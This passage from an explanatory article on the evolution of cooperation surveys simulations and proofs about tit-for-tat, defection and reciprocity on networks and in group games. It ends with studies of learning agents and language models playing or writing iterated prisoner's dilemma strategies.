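| Either | higher | high | ALLD only |
| Square grid | any value from 1 to 2 | low | all three, in steady shares |
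| Random network | low | low | all three, in steady shares |
| Random network | high | low to moderate | mostly all three, in large cycles |

On the square grid, with b = 1.99, all three strategies survived as long as c was below 0.468, nearly half the payoff from a cooperative round. TFT can survive at such a high c because its players form clusters. A TFT player at the corner of a block has two TFT neighbours and earns 2 − 4c, while a defector who meets only TFT players and other defectors earns nothing. The corner player therefore does better when c is below 0.5, which may be why the limit is just under that value.

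Raising b, the reward for defecting, helped TFT survive a higher cost, c. A larger b lets ALLD remove ALLC faster, and this helps TFT because ALLC can outcompete it by cooperating without the cost. Defectors gain nothing from TFT neighbours, whatever the value of b.

On the random network, the effect of small changes in the cost c was hard to predict. With b = 1.6 and 25 million players, the strategies' shares oscillated at c = 0.01, held steady at 0.08, oscillated again for c between 0.125 and 0.17, and held steady at 0.25. At still higher costs, ALLD took over.

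### What population size means on a grid

On a grid, each player meets only four or eight neighbours however many players there are, whereas in a well-mixed population each player meets all the others, so adding players changes every contest. A larger grid has more places where the same small contests happen, usually at different stages. ALLD may be overrunning ALLC in one area while TFT is driving out ALLD in another. If a strategy disappears from one area, it can spread back from a neighbouring one, so the whole grid can keep all three strategies for a very long time. A well-mixed population goes through the cycle together, so each strategy in turn becomes rare everywhere at once.

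The random network lies between these cases because its long-range links synchronise distant players. At high b, each of the three strategies in turn took over almost the whole population. Strategies died out by chance even with 25 million players, so Szolnoki and colleagues gave one player in 100,000 a random strategy after each step. Without such mutation, any finite grid with random copying would eventually be left with a single strategy, but this can take far longer than any simulation runs.

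### How much clustering is enough?

Clustering can be described without a grid. Suppose a player meets someone with its own strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The two quantities that matter are then r and the number of rounds m. For the payoffs of the running example, a rare cooperative strategy can invade ALLD if r exceeds these values:

| Rounds (m) | TFT invades ALLD if r exceeds | ALLC invades ALLD if r exceeds |
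|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 5 | 8% | 31% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 31% |

TFT can invade a population of ALLD players when r > 0.9/(2m + 0.9), where r measures clustering and m is the number of rounds in a match. TFT therefore needs little clustering when matches are long. ALLC gains no such advantage from longer matches because it does not respond to its opponent. Clustering also protects cooperators from defectors, but this effect grows more slowly with r. In ten-round matches without clustering, ALLD can spread in a population of TFT and ALLC players once ALLC exceeds 44%. This limit rises to 51% when r = 10%, and when r is above 50%, ALLD cannot invade even a population made up entirely of ALLC players.

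*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) studied the same combination of repetition and clustering with a far wider choice of strategies. Mutants could use any strategy that a machine with a finite number of internal states can carry out. With repetition alone, the population kept oscillating between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more frequent. The indirect invasions described earlier caused this. Adding a small amount of clustering produced high levels of cooperation, mostly through conditional strategies.

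Cooperation also prevailed when clustering was strong and repetition rare, according to *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), the Max Planck Society's announcement of the work. When clustering is strong, too much repetition can reduce cooperation, because conditional strategies can protect a defecting population from invaders just as TFT protects a cooperating one. This cannot happen with only ALLC, ALLD and TFT, because none of them uses retaliation to defend defection. García's recipe for human cooperation was "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition".

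In *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, Tarnita, Wage and Nowak give exact conditions for ALLC, ALLD and TFT under weak selection. Players belong to sets, such as islands or institutions, and meet only members of their own set, but they compete with everyone to reproduce. Offspring usually stay in their parent's set but sometimes move to a random one. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. Selection works against ALLD if its average share is below one third.

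If b/c is below 3, even endless matches cannot achieve this in a well-mixed population when mutation is rare. If matches last one round, even an unlimited number of sets cannot do it unless

b/c > 1 + (ν + 3)/(ν(ν + 2))

where ν is the population size times the chance that an offspring moves. With ν = 0.5 the right-hand side is 3.8, so a population with b/c = 2 needs both repetition and sets. With ν = 5 it is 1.23, and enough sets suffice on their own. Moving has to be neither too rare nor too common. If offspring almost never move, nearly everyone ends up in the same set, and if they move all the time, the descendants of cooperators do not stay together.

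### Mistakes and other strategies

Mistakes still hurt TFT when players meet only their neighbours on a grid. Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau gave each player its own error rate, drawn from a distribution around a typical value. When that value was about one in a million, TFT eliminated ALLD, but ALLC ended up dominating the grid. At this rate, only about one match in 250 contains a mistake, but two TFT players can then keep retaliating against each other for the rest of the 2,000 rounds.

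At typical error rates near 50%, ALLD took over the whole grid. Retaliation barely works at such rates. If players err 40% of the time, a TFT partner cooperates after 60% of cooperative moves and after 40% of defections. With their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this difference is worth 0.6 to 0.8 in the next round, while cooperating costs 1 to 2 in the current one. (If every player erred exactly half the time, all moves would be coin tosses and no strategy would have an edge.)

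The "mutation" in the paper's title changes a player's error rate, not its strategy. When players copied the winner's error rate along with its strategy, and these rates occasionally mutated, TFT players became more accurate over time. With a typical starting error rate of one in 10,000, TFT filled the grid when the mutation probability was between about 1% and 80%. TFT did not take over when the researchers replaced the neighbours with random players from the whole grid.

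Baek and Kim (2008), in *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game*, placed all 32 strategies that remember one round on a 128 by 128 grid, with four neighbours and matches of 20 rounds on average. Each player in turn compared itself with one random neighbour and copied it if it had earned more. Everyone ended up cooperating, and four strategies survived:

- TFT
- win-stay, lose-shift
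- grim trigger, which defects forever after the opponent's first defection
- a strategy that defects only after the opponent has exploited it

These are exactly the strategies that start by cooperating, continue after mutual cooperation and retaliate when exploited. ALLC is not among them because it never retaliates. When all 32 strategies played each other in a tournament, TFT came only 14th, so its survival depended on the exploitable strategies dying out.

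The replicator equation, which does not model neighbours, left the same four strategies in the same order as the grid. Cooperation therefore did not need the grid to win from such a varied starting population. Clustering matters most when reciprocators are rare, as in the patch of two. When players misremembered 1% of their neighbours' moves, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy often replaced TFT across the entire grid.

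Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, derived a formula for how much repetition helps on any network when selection is weak and mutants are rare. Let τ be the ratio b/c above which cooperation is more common than defection in a game of one round. In endless matches without mistakes, the eight strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, including TFT, lower this ratio to

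(5τ + 1)/(τ + 5)

In large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, τ is roughly that number. Szabó and Fáth also report this rule in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. With four neighbours, repetition therefore reduces the required b/c from 4 to 2.33.

If players make any mistakes, the required ratio returns to 4. Two TFT players who make mistakes cooperate only half the time in an endless match, as often as players who move at random. Strategies that also depend on the player's own last move lower the ratio to about 1.6 with four neighbours when nobody makes mistakes, and they keep some of this advantage as long as mistakes are rare.

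## What changes when many players play one game together?

Every match described so far, on a grid or in a well-mixed population, has had two players, so a TFT player could retaliate against one defector and keep cooperating with everyone else. In a group game, retaliation also hurts every cooperator in the group.

In each round of a repeated public goods game, n players decide whether to contribute. A contribution costs the contributor c (the cost of cooperating, not TFT's complexity cost) and produces a benefit b, which all n players share equally. If i players contribute, each contributor earns ib/n − c and each defector earns ib/n. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own payoff by c − b/n, whatever the others do. The game is a dilemma when b/n < c < b. With n = 5, b = 1.5 and c = 1, five contributors earn 0.5 each. If one of them defects, the defector earns 1.2 and the other four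 earn 0.2 each.

The group size n is separate from the population size N. For example, a population of 1,000 may play in random groups of five. The group size determines how many players share each benefit and react to each move. The population size determines how much chance matters when strategies spread.

### What to copy when the others disagree

A group version of TFT needs a rule for what to do after a round in which only some of the others contributed. *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) uses a threshold. A player contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if at least k of the other players contributed in the round before. With k = 0 the player is ALLC. With k = n, where n is the group size, the threshold can never be met because there are only n − 1 other players, and theorists treat this case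 as ALLD. In a group of two, k = 1 is TFT, but in a group of five, any k from 1 to 4 could be considered the group version of TFT.

Tit-for-tat can respond to a group by degrees instead of setting a threshold for how many others must cooperate. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) considers proportional tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of the others who cooperated in the previous round. In the version in *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas*, players choose how much to contribute and move that amount towards the others' average.

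Over an endless game, a proportional TFT player always earns exactly the average of the other members' payoffs, just as TFT does against a single opponent. Threshold strategies do not guarantee this, so Hilbe and colleagues suggest that the proportional version is the more natural extension of TFT to groups. But equal payoffs within a group do not determine which strategy spreads, because players also compare themselves with members of other groups.

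### How many reciprocators it takes to start

In *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988), the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed how the threshold strategies fare against ALLD and concluded that cooperation becomes harder to establish as groups grow.

The strictest reciprocator, which continues only if everyone else contributed, shows why. Suppose that a share x of a large population uses this strategy, that the rest use ALLD, and that groups form at random. In the first round a reciprocator loses c − b/n by contributing. Cooperation continues only if all n − 1 other members are reciprocators too, which happens with probability x^(n−1), and it then pays b − c in each of the remaining m − 1 rounds. Reciprocators therefore earn more than defectors if

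x^(n−1) × (b − c) × (m − 1) > c − b/n

The next table gives the share they need when c = 1. The figures are calculated from this formula, not taken from any of the papers. A game with a 90% chance of another round after each one lasts ten rounds on average.

| Group size n | b = 1.5, 10 rounds | b = 1.5, 100 rounds | b = 0.85n, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 33% | 10% | 10% |
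| 5 | 63% | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 83% | 64% | 51% |
| 20 | 92% | 81% | 70% |

For n = 2 the condition reduces to the two-player threshold x*. Raising the number of rounds from 10 to 100 divides the required share of strict reciprocators by 11 in pairs, but only by the ninth root of 11, about 1.3, in groups of ten. In the last column, the benefit grows with group size so that a contributor always gets back 85% of the cost. Even then, strict reciprocators must make up half the population when n = 10.

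These figures concern only how cooperation starts. Once everyone else is a strict reciprocator, a lone defector gains c − b/n in the first round and loses b − c in every later round. With b = 1.5, four rounds are enough to keep defectors out of groups of any size.

### Tolerating some defectors

A reciprocator with a lower threshold k does not need a group made up entirely of its own kind. Its contribution pays off when exactly k others are reciprocators, because without it they would all stop. If more than k are, the group would carry on anyway, and the player would do better as a defector. Lowering k makes full cooperation easier to start but also easier to exploit. With n = 5, b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds, the same kind of calculation gives:

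| Others who must contribute (k) | Reciprocators earn more than ALLD above | ALLD earns more again above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | never |
| 3 | 22% | 92% |
| 2 | 11% | 63% |
| 1 | never | – |

With k = 3 the population settles at a stable mixture with 8% defectors, and with k = 2 at one with 37%. The two-player game has no stable mixture of TFT and ALLD. With k = 1 the reciprocators never earn more than the defectors, because two contributors in a group of five earn only 0.2 each per round.

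All of these strategies still fail when they are very rare. In two-player games, a little clustering solves this problem, because a TFT player needs to meet only one other TFT player. Boyd and colleagues ask whether the same holds for groups. In their model, people live in bands within larger ethnolinguistic groups. Few people migrate between the larger groups, so members of a band are slightly more likely than chance to share a strategy by descent.

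If this relatedness is 5%, their formula implies that a rare reciprocator's partner in a pair is also a reciprocator 5% of the time. In a band of ten, all nine others are reciprocators in about one in 6.9 million cases, but at least two are reciprocators in 9.5% of cases. If b is four times c, a strategy that requires three contributors, including itself, can spread when matches last about 14 rounds. A strategy that requires all ten needs matches of nearly a million rounds. Earlier models, including Boyd and Richerson's, treated the other members as independent draws, which would make a band of ten reciprocators rarer still, at one in 512 billion. In reality, one relative in the band makes a second more likely.

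Boyd and colleagues conclude that tolerant strategies can get started if groups are small and relatedness is at the high end of the estimates for foraging peoples. The population then reaches a mixture in which contributors are a minority. If b is only twice c, a threshold of a quarter of the band never works, because contributing brings no net gain until half the band does it. The model is also a best case for cooperation because it assumes that cooperative groups can grow instead of competing for a fixed number of places. The researchers think punishing non-contributors explains widespread human cooperation better than withholding contributions does.

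### What population size does

In a finite population, a strategy can pass its threshold by chance, but this takes more luck in larger groups. In groups of five, for example, a strict reciprocator gains nothing until there are at least four others like it and four of them happen to be in its group.

The one-third rule for pairs came from averaging a newcomer's payoff lead over all shares x, with weight 1 − x. The same average for strict reciprocators shows that, in a large population under weak selection, one of them takes over with a probability above 1/N if x*, now the threshold share for groups of n, satisfies

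(x*)^(n−1) < 2 / (n(n+1))

When n = 2, the right-hand side is one third. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, matches must last more than 2.5 rounds in pairs, 22 rounds in groups of five, 94.5 in groups of ten and 389.5 in groups of twenty. The required length grows roughly in proportion to the square of the group size.

In *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, Eriksson and Lindgren varied the population size N while holding the group size n at six. Each player makes the same move against all five others and earns the average of five two-player games, with T = 1.6, R = 1, P = 0.33 and S = 0. The population can contain all seven threshold strategies, from ALLC to ALLD. Everyone except ALLD starts by cooperating. Players who see too few cooperators stop cooperating, which may make others stop too. Payoffs count only the moves the group settles into, so a reciprocator loses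 nothing by cooperating in the first round.

Earlier work by Per Molander implies that, if mutants are very rare, such a population can settle into a stable mixture of ALLD and one threshold strategy. Here that strategy is k = 2, the lowest threshold at which cooperating gives a higher payoff than mutual defection (2/5 against 0.33). With these payoffs, the mixture works out to about 12% threshold players and 88% ALLD. A threshold player finds the two partners it needs in only about one group in nine, so nearly all moves are defections. As groups get larger, the payoff in such mixtures falls towards P.

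With steady mutation, Eriksson and Lindgren found cycles and mixtures with much more cooperation (*Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2005). With six players per group and a mutation rate of 0.0001, the population first comes close to the mixture of ALLD and k = 2. Players with k = 5, who cooperate only if everyone else does, then slowly become more common, probably because they behave almost exactly like ALLD in a population full of defectors. Once there are enough of them to form groups made up entirely of k = 5 players, ALLD collapses, and a long period of cooperation follows while the shares of the cooperative strategies drift. Eriksson and Lindgren also found that larger groups can raise or lower average cooperation, depending on the payoffs. Boyd and Richerson's conclusion therefore describes populations with rare mutations better than those with steady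 mutation.

The cycle also depends on N:

- With 100 million players, the simulation follows the equations closely.
- With a million, the cycles continue, but their length varies.
- With 10,000, the population switches between irregular cycles and long spells in which three or more strategies coexist.

Eriksson and Lindgren traced nearly all of this to chance in which players reproduce, while chance in which mutants arrive made little difference, even with 10,000 players. They suspect that the equations have stable mixtures that few starting points lead to, and that random fluctuations push a smaller population into and out of these mixtures, but they did not establish this.

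### Cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators

People in experiments often fall into three types much like ALLC, ALLD and a loose form of TFT. In a 2010 experiment, Jelena Grujić and colleagues had volunteers play a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, each choosing a single move to play against all eight neighbours. A large minority nearly always defected, and a few nearly always cooperated. The rest were "moody" conditional cooperators. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they cooperated at a low rate, however many of their neighbours had cooperated. All three types earned about the same, which suggested an equilibrium.

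*On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2012) tests that idea with the replicator equation for a well-mixed population. "Cooperators" cooperate with a fixed probability p near one, and "defectors" cooperate with probability 1 − p. The game never ends, so payoffs are long-run averages. The payoff values, T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0, come from the experiment.

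For groups of two, the behaviour measured in the experiment gave no stable mixture of the three types. Values close to the measured ones did, with 11% cooperators, 39% defectors and 50% conditional cooperators. Universal defection was also stable, so the starting mix decided between the two. The results for larger groups were less favourable to coexistence:

| Group size n | Stable mixture of all three types |
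|---|---|
| 2 | exists for a wide range of behaviour |
| 3 | exists, but depends more closely on how players behave |
| 4 | exists in a very narrow range, and most starting mixes lead to defection |
| 5 | none found |
| very large | impossible |

The proof for very large groups relies on the fact that no single player can affect how much the others cooperate. All three types then face the same level of cooperation, so whoever cooperates least earns most. Defectors always beat cooperators, and conditional cooperators beat defectors only if they cooperate less often than defectors do. Grujić and colleagues point out that conditional cooperators can take over the whole population for some parameters, even starting from defection, but in a very large group they can do this only by cooperating less than the defectors they replace. With the behaviour measured in the two experiments, conditional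 cooperators in a population of their own kind would cooperate about 31% to 34% of the time, so defectors, who cooperate 17% of the time, would displace them.

The model therefore cannot explain the coexistence seen in the experiment, where each player was in effect in a group of nine. The researchers suggest that people may treat a group as one average opponent and apply habits suited to two-player games. They also note that the model leaves out differences among real conditional cooperators, and that the replicator equation may not correctly describe how such habits arise. Replacing the moody conditional cooperators with plain ones, who ignore their own last move, changed the numerical results but not the overall pattern.

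### Strategies that can hold a group together

In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) simulated a population of 100 players with b twice c, and varied the group size. Players could use ALLC, ALLD, proportional TFT, a generous strategy or an extortionate one. The generous strategy always cooperates after full cooperation and forgives some defections, but earns less than the others when cooperation fails. The extortionate strategy reciprocates just enough to earn more than the group average.

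In groups of four, the population cycled much as in pairs. Proportional TFT or extortion displaced the defectors, generous players followed, ALLC drifted in, and the defectors returned. In groups of eight, the population ended up with defectors or extortionists. The generous strategy was the most common only in groups of fewer than six. This fits the formula for when a lone defector earns more than the generous players around it, which for this strategy happens in groups of more than six. Less generous strategies resist defectors in larger groups, but the larger the group, the less generous they must be.

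*Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* (Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2014) reports a more hopeful result for groups of two to ten, also in a population of 100. Players could respond in any way to the number of contributors in the last round. Matches averaged 25 rounds, and players made mistakes in 5% of moves. The strategy that prevailed contributed only after a unanimous round, whether everyone had contributed or nobody had. For two players this is win-stay, lose-shift, and in larger groups it recovers from mistakes and keeps out ALLC in the same way.

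The two studies differ in how much a group can gain. Pinheiro and colleagues let the benefit grow with the group, so that a contribution always returned 85% of its cost to the contributor. In a group of ten, a contribution produced 8.5 times its cost, compared with twice its cost in the other study. Many shared resources do not become more productive when more people use them.

Mistakes also reduce cooperation more in large groups, because the rule depends on unanimity. If everyone in a group follows it and errs in 5% of moves, two players cooperate in about 86% of moves, ten players in 59% and twenty in 37%.

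Longer memories let similar strategies work when the benefit is small. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, looked for strategies that keep cooperating with their own kind, recover from mistakes within a few rounds, and retaliate for long enough to deter defectors. They proved that every such strategy is equivalent to an all-or-none rule, which cooperates only if all members made the same move as each other in each of the last K rounds. The rule is an equilibrium if K is at least the one-round gain from defecting divided by the loss from each round of punishment. In the public goods game this means

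K ≥ (c − b/n) / (b − c)

With b = 1.5 and c = 1, once everybody cooperates, remembering one round is enough to maintain cooperation in groups of two or three, and remembering two rounds is enough in every larger group. This does not help a few all-or-none players in a population of defectors, because they would seldom be grouped with one another.

Players can regain some of the lost influence by coordinating. Hilbe and colleagues, in their paper on alliances, calculated when players can fix the average payoff of the rest of the group, whatever the others do. If b is 1.5 times c, one player can do this in groups of up to six, but in a group of twenty it takes an alliance of four who follow the same strategy. Such an alliance could reward or punish the other players, but the calculation does not show that alliances would form or spread.

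Another remedy is to add pairwise games to the group game. Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016), in *Think global, act local*, ran an experiment with groups averaging 39 people. After each round of a public goods game, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours on a ring. They cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the common pot, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them. A player could retaliate against one free rider without withdrawing cooperation from the whole group, which the threshold strategies cannot do.

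## What happens when the players are learning agents or language models?

In most of the models so far, a strategy spreads because players copy it or because its users reproduce. A learning agent instead adjusts its own strategy to raise its payoff, without comparing that payoff with others'. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play their own strategies, which rarely match ALLC, ALLD or TFT exactly.

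### Agents that follow their own payoff

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents playing endless matches in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. As before, a strategy is a pair of probabilities, p of cooperating after the other player cooperated and q after a defection. Both stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which acts like a small rate of mistakes. At each step, every agent uses gradient ascent, which means it finds the small change in p and q that would raise its average payoff against the whole population fastest. All agents then make their changes at once, and an agent's learning rate sets how far it moves.

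One more cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by c. An opponent whose p exceeds its q by r responds with r more cooperative moves on average, which raises the player's payoff by br. Cooperating more therefore increases the player's total payoff only against opponents for whom r is greater than c/b, which is 0.5 in the main simulations.

At the start p and q were random, so r averaged zero and all the agents became less cooperative. When they all had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting (ALLD). When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it settled close to a generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) that forgives about half of all defections, and payoffs were nearly as high as under full cooperation.

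The outcome depended on the slow learners. By the time their strategies had changed much, most other agents were defecting. Against constant defectors p hardly matters, because there is almost no cooperation to respond to. The slow learners therefore lowered q and kept a high p, which made them TFT players.

### When all learners end at TFT or all at ALLD

Both populations passed through a stage in which every agent's q was at its minimum, so agents differed only in p, ranging from ALLD to TFT. Wolfe and Plotkin prove one condition for each outcome. These conditions apply to the population at this stage, not to the random mixture it started from.

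Let r be the learner's own p − q and s the opponent's. Each opponent adds to the learner's incentive to raise p by an amount proportional to

(bs − c)(s + 1) / (1 − rs)²

which is positive if s is above c/b and negative if it is below. The learner's total incentive is the average over all opponents.

All agents end at TFT if the average of (bs − c)(s + 1) is above zero and q stays at its minimum. That average is the incentive of an ALLD player, whose r is zero. The proof has three steps:

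1. The larger a learner's own r, the more weight the denominator gives to opponents with a high s. If an ALLD player has a reason to raise p, everyone else does too.
2. Everyone raises p, so every s rises or stays the same, and the average cannot fall.
3. The condition therefore holds again at the next step, and all agents reach TFT after finitely many steps, whatever their learning rates.

In a population of only TFT and ALLD players, a learner playing ALLD earns more by becoming slightly more responsive only if TFT's share exceeds c/(2b − c), which is one third when c is half of b. Under the replicator equation, the threshold for TFT in the same game is only about 0.2%. The thresholds differ because an imitator can switch from ALLD to TFT at once, whereas a learner considers only small changes.

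For ALLD, the proof needs an upper limit on the incentive that holds for every learner. Wolfe and Plotkin obtain one by choosing, for each opponent separately, the r that maximizes that opponent's contribution. This is the smallest r for opponents with s below c/b and the largest r for those above it. If the average of these contributions is still negative, every agent lowers p, and the limit can only fall further. Agents with an incentive to lower p also have an incentive to lower q, so q stays at its minimum without any added restriction.

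This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because no learner has both the smallest and the largest r. The limit is therefore usually higher than any learner's actual incentive. For example, take b = 1 and c = 0.5, and suppose 30% of agents have s = 0.6 and 70% have s = 0.4. The limit is about +0.20, so the condition fails. But the actual incentive is about −0.05 for both groups and stays negative as they lower p, so they all end at ALLD.

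Neither simulated population met either condition when it first reached this stage. The population with equal learning rates met the ALLD condition by step 1,900. The population with varied rates left this stage before it met the TFT condition, because agents near TFT had already begun to forgive. Agents who are free to change q do not stay at TFT. Once every opponent's r is above c/b, forgiving more also raises an agent's payoff, so q rises until r equals c/b. At that point no agent can change its payoff by changing its strategy.

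If forgiveness goes past this point, a few agents start to exploit the others, who then forgive less. These swings died down in the simulations, unlike the endless cycle that imitation produces with ALLC, ALLD and TFT. When Wolfe and Plotkin made every agent more forgiving by one millionth, the population with varied learning rates recovered from defection, while the one with equal rates fell back to it. Small random errors in the learning steps also led a population with equal rates to cooperate, so the ALLD outcome requires learning that is both uniform and exact. As in the Moran process, luck matters more in small populations. With ten agents, the same settings could lead to either outcome, while with 1,000 the result was almost always the same.

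### Copying can reach the highest payoff too

Learning is not necessary for a good outcome. Nowak's simulations of large populations with frequent mutation, which appeared earlier, used only random mutation and pairwise copying. Each player had two matches per step on average, so payoffs depended heavily on luck. With 1,000 players, a mutation rate of 0.01 and strategies that remember two rounds, the population reached the highest possible payoff in all 289 games tested. In the games where taking turns exploiting each other pays more than steady cooperation, the players took turns.

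The population fell short of the highest payoff in the prisoner's dilemma when players could use only the 16 strategies that remember one round and respond to it almost without randomness, which include ALLC, ALLD and TFT. With the same population size and mutation rate, it reached that payoff when the probabilities of cooperating could take any value.

### Learning beside players who never change

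Real populations may contain players who never adapt. *Game Dynamics and Equilibrium Computation in the Population Protocol Model* (Alistarh, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) studies a population in which some agents always play ALLC, some always play ALLD and the rest play GTFT. A population protocol is a computer-science model in which simple agents meet in random pairs. Each GTFT agent has one of k evenly spaced levels of forgiveness, from zero to a fixed maximum. It moves up one level after meeting an ALLC or GTFT agent and down one after meeting an ALLD agent.

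Let β be the share of ALLD agents. In the long run each level has (1 − β)/β times as many users as the level below it. The formula for average forgiveness gives these values, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Share of ALLD | 5 levels | 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 99% |
| 20% | 92% | 98% |
| 40% | 69% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 31% | 10% |
| 80% | 8% | 2% |

With more levels, the learners respond more sharply to whether defectors are in the majority. When most agents defect, the learners end up close to plain TFT. The process is a version of the Ehrenfest model, with agents as balls and levels as a row of urns. It takes longer to settle when there are more levels, but the time grows only slightly faster than the number of agents, whereas the earlier wait for ALLC and TFT to become uniform grew exponentially.

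The rule itself does not use payoffs. Alistarh and colleagues show that each move is at least as good as staying at the same level against the opponent just met, provided matches are long enough and the maximum forgiveness is low enough. They also show that, if at most a third of agents are ALLD and the payoffs meet further conditions, no GTFT agent could gain much by choosing a different level, and the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The numbers of ALLC and ALLD agents never change, so the model cannot show whether defection would spread.

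### Language models that write strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. ChatGPT-4o then turned the descriptions into computer code. The researchers compared three styles of instruction:

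- **Default** explains the game and asks for a strategy.
- **Refine** also asks the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it.
- **Prose** describes a situation such as a trade negotiation without using game theory terms, and only later asks the model to adapt its plan to the game.

Twelve players, each with one attitude, then went through a Moran process with full selection strength. For every match, each player drew a random strategy from the 25 for its attitude. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In some runs, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. The population started with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players and two of each other attitude, and each run ended when only one attitude remained.

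In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, in the order Default, Refine, Prose.

| Model | 4 aggressive of 12 | 8 aggressive of 12 | 4 of 12, with mistakes | 8 of 12, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
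| ChatGPT-4o | 14, 19, 13% | 66, 49, 35% | 16, 28, 23% | 59, 63, 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4, 16, 14% | 36, 50, 41% | 15, 37, 17% | 41, 60, 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2, 23, 5% | 12, 59, 32% | 24, 29, 28% | 60, 62, 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2, 21, 24% | 24, 56, 65% | 20, 36, 40% | 61, 73, 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14, 27, 19% | 36, 62, 60% | 31, 32, 36% | 63, 66, 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2, 4, 12% | 22, 28, 46% | 14, 25, 31% | 52, 60, 66% |
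| If payoffs had no effect | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| ALLD against TFT (calculated) | 1% | 20% | 17% | 54% |

Without mistakes, the aggressive attitude never took over more often than it would have by chance. With mistakes, it did so in seven of the 36 cases, four of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zúñiga Bolívar counts two such cases among the newer models that started with eight aggressive players, but the published figures show a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the Prose instructions, where the aggressive attitude took over 70% of the time.

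The last row, which is not from either paper, applies the Moran formula from the section on takeovers to 12 players, with ALLD in place of the aggressive attitude and TFT in place of the other two. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini under the Default instructions are within three percentage points of this row in every column. The model's aggressive strategies almost always defected, and Willis and colleagues had observed that cooperative and neutral strategies usually open with cooperation and then play roughly like TFT. The two-strategy theory therefore predicts the outcome well for this model, including the damage that mistakes do.

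The drift from TFT to ALLC, which drives the cycle in the three-strategy model, has no clear counterpart here. Cooperative and neutral players earned nearly the same from each other, so chance often decided which of them took over, but both usually retaliated against defectors. The runs also had no mutation, so defectors could not return once they had disappeared. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperative players took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and instructions that started evenly and had no mistakes. The difference in how often cooperative and neutral players took over means little, because their strategies were so similar.

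The Refine instructions made aggressive strategies more cooperative and more successful. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggressive strategies earned 1.00 a round from each other under Default and 2.43 under Refine. Full cooperation would earn 3. They took over in 59% of runs that started with eight aggressive players, up from 12% under Default. A population labelled aggressive may therefore cooperate most of the time.

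Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model is the best predictor of the outcome. The evidence is limited, because changing the instructions could matter as much as changing the company. Each company's model also wrote the code for its own strategies, so differences in coding ability may have affected the outcome. The 500 runs reused the same 75 strategies for each model and style, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the model wrote a new set.

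### Language models that choose each move

A model can also play directly, choosing each move after reading the match history. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies this way in 38 games. The models played against each other and against fixed strategies, including ALLC, ALLD and TFT. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

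In games of ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. As the opening section showed, a player who defects only in the last round earns more against TFT than TFT players earn from each other, so it could invade a TFT population directly. None of the three fixed strategies can do this. Affonso's tests had no copying or reproduction, so they do not show which model's behaviour would spread.

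A model that plays directly can also respond to the kind of opponent it faces. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) had a model play five fixed strategies and measured, sentence by sentence, how its written reasoning related to its next move. In one game it shows, the probability of defecting rose sharply once the model had identified its opponent as ALLC, whereas a TFT player would have kept cooperating. If models often behave this way, ALLC could not drift into a population of them without a payoff disadvantage, as it can among TFT players.

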